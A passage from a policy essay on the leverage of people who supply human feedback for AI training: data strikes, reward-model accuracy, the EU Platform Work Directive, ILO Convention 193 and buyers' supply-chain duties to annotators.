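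An early OpenAI experiment, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), provides better evidence on RLHF. Doubling the preference data used to train a reward model raised its accuracy at predicting people's choices by about 1.1%. This suggests that a strike that halved the data would lower accuracy by roughly the same amount.

| Share of comparisons withheld | Fall in the reward model's accuracy |
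|---|---|
| 10% | about 0.2% |
| 50% | about 1.1% |
| 75% | about 2.2% |
| 90% | about 3.7% |

Doubling the size of the reward model raised accuracy by about 1.8%, so a company that lost half its comparisons could in theory make up for the loss with a reward model about 50% larger. The experiment used old models and summaries of Reddit posts, and this estimate may not hold when very little data is left. Still, a strike that relies on numbers alone would need most contributors to join.

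The availability of substitutes further weakens the effect of withholding feedback. If users withheld a million comparisons, replacing them would cost $1 million at a dollar each, or $10,000 with AI judgements at a cent each. Neither substitute would fully replace what users know about their own purposes, but a large company could afford both.

A strike can also backfire on the strikers. Take the 100 tenants again, 60 of whom prefer short letters and 40 thorough ones. With β at 0.1, the finished model writes the thorough letter about 1.7% of the time. If half of the 40 stop rating in protest, the recorded split becomes 60 to 20, and the model writes the thorough letter only about once in 59,000 times. A group with unusual preferences loses its influence by withdrawing, so striking makes sense only if it wants something other than better answers, such as a change in the terms.

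Users may do better by giving their data to a competitor than by withholding it. Vincent and Hecht (2021) call this "conscious data contribution" and simulated it in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?* In some cases, when 20% of users gave their data to a small competitor, it got 80% of the way to the original company's best performance. Additional data improves a model less as the dataset grows, so the same data can help a small company much more than losing it hurts a large one. For chatbots, the ban on training rival models restricts this, but users can still give a competitor their own prompts and rate its answers.

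Arena's voters have more power than most users who supply feedback, though less over the rankings than one might expect. The site collects about 60 million votes a year, or roughly 164,000 a day. If 90% of voters stayed away, the remaining 16,400 daily votes could still give 16 new models their first 1,000 votes every day. But Arena would have about 90% less data to sell, and votes bought from annotators would be a poor substitute.

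Organisations can act faster than individuals. A university could withhold thousands of people's ratings in an afternoon by switching off Claude's rating buttons for its whole account. A large customer that does this should tell Anthropic what would bring the ratings back. Otherwise the change will look like an ordinary privacy setting.

### What EU law gives annotators

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, was written with delivery riders and drivers in mind but also covers online work. As a directive, it sets goals that each member state had to meet through its own laws by 2 December 2026.

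Suppose an annotator in Milan compares letters for a platform based in California. Their rights depend on the answers to a few questions.

To count as a digital labour platform under the European Union's directive, a company must provide a service at least partly online, at a customer's request, with paid work by individuals as an essential part. It must also use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. The directive's explanatory recitals describe sites for small online tasks "such as tagging" as a type of labour platform. They don't mention preference comparisons, but it is hard to see why these would be different.

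The rules apply to work done in the EU, wherever the company is based. They cover an annotator in Milan but not one doing identical tasks in Nairobi, even if the platform's head office is in Berlin.

If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls an annotator's work, the law presumes that the annotator is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Fixed rates, strict time limits and scores used to decide who gets the next task would all help the annotator's case. A doctor who negotiates a fee and chooses how to do the work might still count as self-employed. The presumption helps someone who brings a case, but it doesn't automatically make every contractor an employee. For contracts already running on 2 December 2026, it covers only the period from that date.

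**What may the software do?** Here the main protections apply to self-employed annotators too:

- The platform has to explain which data its systems use, how much the main factors count, and what can get an account suspended.
- A human being must decide to suspend or close an account. The annotator gets written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.
- If the annotator asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.
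- Automated systems may not collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work, which is relevant to disputes like the one over Outlier's tracking. They may not process private conversations or predict whether someone will join a union.

The directive also bans automated systems from processing data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. So even if the theory that strain changes annotators' preferences is right, platforms couldn't use software to detect stressed annotators and discard their judgements. They could still record how long shifts last and shorten them.

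Under the directive, a platform must give annotators a way to contact one another and their representatives privately, and may not monitor it. This could be the directive's most useful rule for people who work from home. The platform must also tell representatives how many people work through it and which intermediaries it uses. If asked, it must give the average hours and income of its regular workers. If an annotator shows facts suggesting that they lost their work for using these rights, the platform has to prove that it had another reason, a rule that would have been useful to the dismissed GlobalLogic raters.

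An annotator hired through a staffing firm must get the same protection as one who contracts with the platform directly. Countries can make both companies liable for the full claim, so that a worker can still collect if the staffing firm goes bankrupt, but the directive requires this only "where appropriate". Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, think subcontracting is such a serious problem in German food delivery that banning it would help. The directive also does little about a client such as Meta, which buys the work but may not be a platform itself.

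### Which countries have acted

Citing EUobserver, Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the directive's deadline. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans.

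Some large countries are well behind. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that France was still drafting its law and that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft. Unions also fear that some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing ones, as *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports. Under the directive, implementing it isn't a valid reason to reduce the protection workers already have.

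An annotator in Berlin generally can't sue a private platform under the directive alone. A German court should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and someone who loses money because of the delay may have a claim against the state. The European Commission can also take late governments to court. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch, who want the Commission to act quickly, point out that Germany had to pay €34 million for missing the deadline on a whistleblower directive.

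Existing law offers some protection in the meantime. In August 2026, before the directive was due, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers. Annotators can also request their own records under data protection law and pool the results. If 200 people on one platform did this, they could work out median pay and how often accounts are suspended, without waiting for published figures. Dencik, Brand and Murphy (2024) interviewed 15 British unions for *What do data rights do for workers?* and found that unions see such rights as one way to deal with workplaces run on data. The records can show that pay is low, but the union still has to bargain for higher pay.

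### The new global convention

On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026). The convention, known as Convention 193, passed by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions.

The ILO's Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention covers all paid platform work, online or in person, however the worker's contract classifies them. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work as an example. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems they use. On request, they must also explain significant harmful decisions in writing and review decisions that withhold pay or close an account.

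The ILO's platform work convention contains clear compromises. Employees must receive at least the minimum wage where there is one, but countries need only "give consideration" to extending that to the self-employed. The law of the country where the work is done should "preferably" govern the contract, which leaves platforms room to dispute which law applies. Governments may also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if they report their reasons. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, still considers the convention a major advance, particularly because it brings self-employed people under rules on safety and automated decisions. De Stefano discloses having advised the workers' side during the negotiations.

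The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it takes effect a year after the second ratification. Even if two countries ratified this month, nobody could rely on it before December 2027. RIPESS (2026), a network of cooperatives and similar groups, calls it "necessary, but not sufficient", and wants further guidance that supports worker-owned platforms.

National laws also vary in what they cover. OnLabor's *Governing Platform Work* finds that new laws in Latin America recognise platform workers but do little to limit how their data is used, to let them challenge automated decisions or to secure their collective rights.

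| Contributor | EU directive | Convention 193 |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotator in Milan, Californian platform** | Covered | Covered if Italy ratifies |
| **Annotator in Nairobi, same platform** | Not covered | Covered if Kenya ratifies |
| **Employee in an outsourcing company's office** | Covered only if a platform organises the work | The same uncertainty |
| **Arena voter** | Not covered | Not covered |
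| **User pressing thumbs-up** | Not covered | Not covered |

### What these rules leave out for unpaid people

Both sets of rules cover only paid work, and the directive's recitals also exclude organisers of volunteers. The tenant and Arena's voters therefore have no right under either to an explanation, a private channel or a representative, however much a company earns from their judgements.

Legal protections for platform workers give companies a small reason to keep feedback unpaid. If Arena paid 12 cents a vote, a voter in Italy could argue that the site had become a labour platform and owed them written reasons for closing their account. Not every thumbs-up is a job, but someone who rates answers for hours each week could reasonably get some of the same protections without becoming an employee.

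Users mostly have to rely on consumer and data protection law. In these areas, EU countries must let approved organisations, such as consumer groups, bring cases on behalf of many people at once. This helps because a single click is worth too little to sue over. A consumer group could challenge a company for training on conversations after users had opted out, but it couldn't use such a case to demand a share of the revenue.

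Transparency about reuse would help users organise, since they can't bargain over a use they don't know about. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the Commission's template has a section on data collected from users. But the summary describes the whole dataset, so the tenants' union can't learn from it whether a developer trained on its members' ratings.

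A better record would state the purpose of each type of feedback, the models it went into, and any outside company that received it. A company that sells feedback already has to know what it sold and to whom. The record would also separate feedback used for training from feedback used for evaluation. Developers may object that this reveals their methods, but they could publish broad categories and leave out the exact mixture.

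### What buyers owe the people in their supply chain

A developer that buys annotation can change working conditions without waiting for a new law. The Cairo Review's *AI's Dark Secrets* (2026) argues that multinationals should be accountable for data workers' wellbeing. In practice, this means the developer has to look beyond its direct supplier.

Some laws already encourage this. Since 2017, France has required its largest companies to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious abuses in their supply chains. The EU adopted a broader due diligence law in 2024, but then delayed it and limited it to fewer companies, so an assessor should check whether it still covers a particular buyer.

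Voluntary standards are more specific to the work. The Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include large AI developers. In its sourcing guidelines for data work, it asks buyers to pay above the local living wage, test tasks in a pilot, give clear instructions and keep a channel open for workers' questions. Fairwork's scores also cover contracts, management and whether workers have a collective voice.

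These are useful checklists, and the pilot is an especially good idea because it shows how long a task really takes before anyone sets the rate. But a buyer can endorse a guideline and ignore it, and annotators can't enforce a promise they aren't party to. The buyer should put the important parts in its contract with the supplier:

| Contract term | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The supplier names every company in the chain | Workers not knowing who their employer or client is |
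| Annotators may enforce the pay terms themselves | A promise that only the buyer can act on |
| Secrecy covers the model and leaves out pay and conditions | Workers being unable to compare wages |
| The supplier stays neutral if workers organise | Pressure or dismissals when a union forms |
| The buyer funds a notice period if it ends the contract | Task queues emptying overnight |

The last term is relatively cheap. A month's pay for all 1,108 people whom Sama laid off in April 2026 would come to about $255,000 if each earned what Grace did. Highly paid specialists would cost more, but they are better able to negotiate notice for themselves.

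Buyers should ask workers about this directly, because a supplier's report will probably be flattering. They should interview workers away from managers, include some former workers, and pay everyone for their time.

### Whether stricter rules just move the work

The most common objection to these tactics is that annotation can move to another country almost overnight. If Italy tightens its rules, for example, a platform can recruit fewer people there. Clients have ended contracts after a pay rise and during lawsuits, though the timing doesn't prove that either was the cause. The industry has also recruited workers where people are desperate. *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026) introduces Posada's research on Venezuelans who became some of the industry's most important data workers during their country's economic collapse.

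But stricter rules wouldn't move all the work abroad. Suppose an annotator costs $20 an hour in Italy and $8 abroad, and new rules raise the Italian cost to $23. If a job was still in Italy before the change, having it done there was presumably worth at least $12 an hour more to the buyer than having it done abroad. Now it has to be worth at least $15 more, so the jobs at risk are those where the difference is between $12 and $15. Checking answers about Italian tenancy law will probably stay in Italy, while generic labelling that anyone can do may have left years ago.

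Many of the rules also cost very little. Suppose a platform closes 1,000 accounts a month and spends half an hour on each decision and its written reasons, at $40 an hour. If its annotators work 500,000 paid hours a month, the total of $20,000 adds 4 cents to the cost of each hour, which is hardly enough to justify moving the work to another country. Minimum wages and sick pay cost much more, so the objection that platforms will move the work is stronger there. Platforms may also give routine comparisons to an AI grader instead of sending them abroad.

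Duties on buyers are harder to escape because they apply wherever the work is done. If a developer must make sure its annotators are paid for training time, it cannot escape that duty by moving the work from Nairobi to Manila. It might still avoid countries where abuses are likely, which could hurt the people who most need the work, so a good rule would have buyers try to fix a problem before leaving.

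Nobody can yet measure how many jobs the directive will move, because its deadline has only just passed. It should produce some evidence, though, since platforms will have to report how many people work through them in each EU country, and most will have to update the figures every six months. If annotation leaves Italy, unions there should be able to see the change in these figures.
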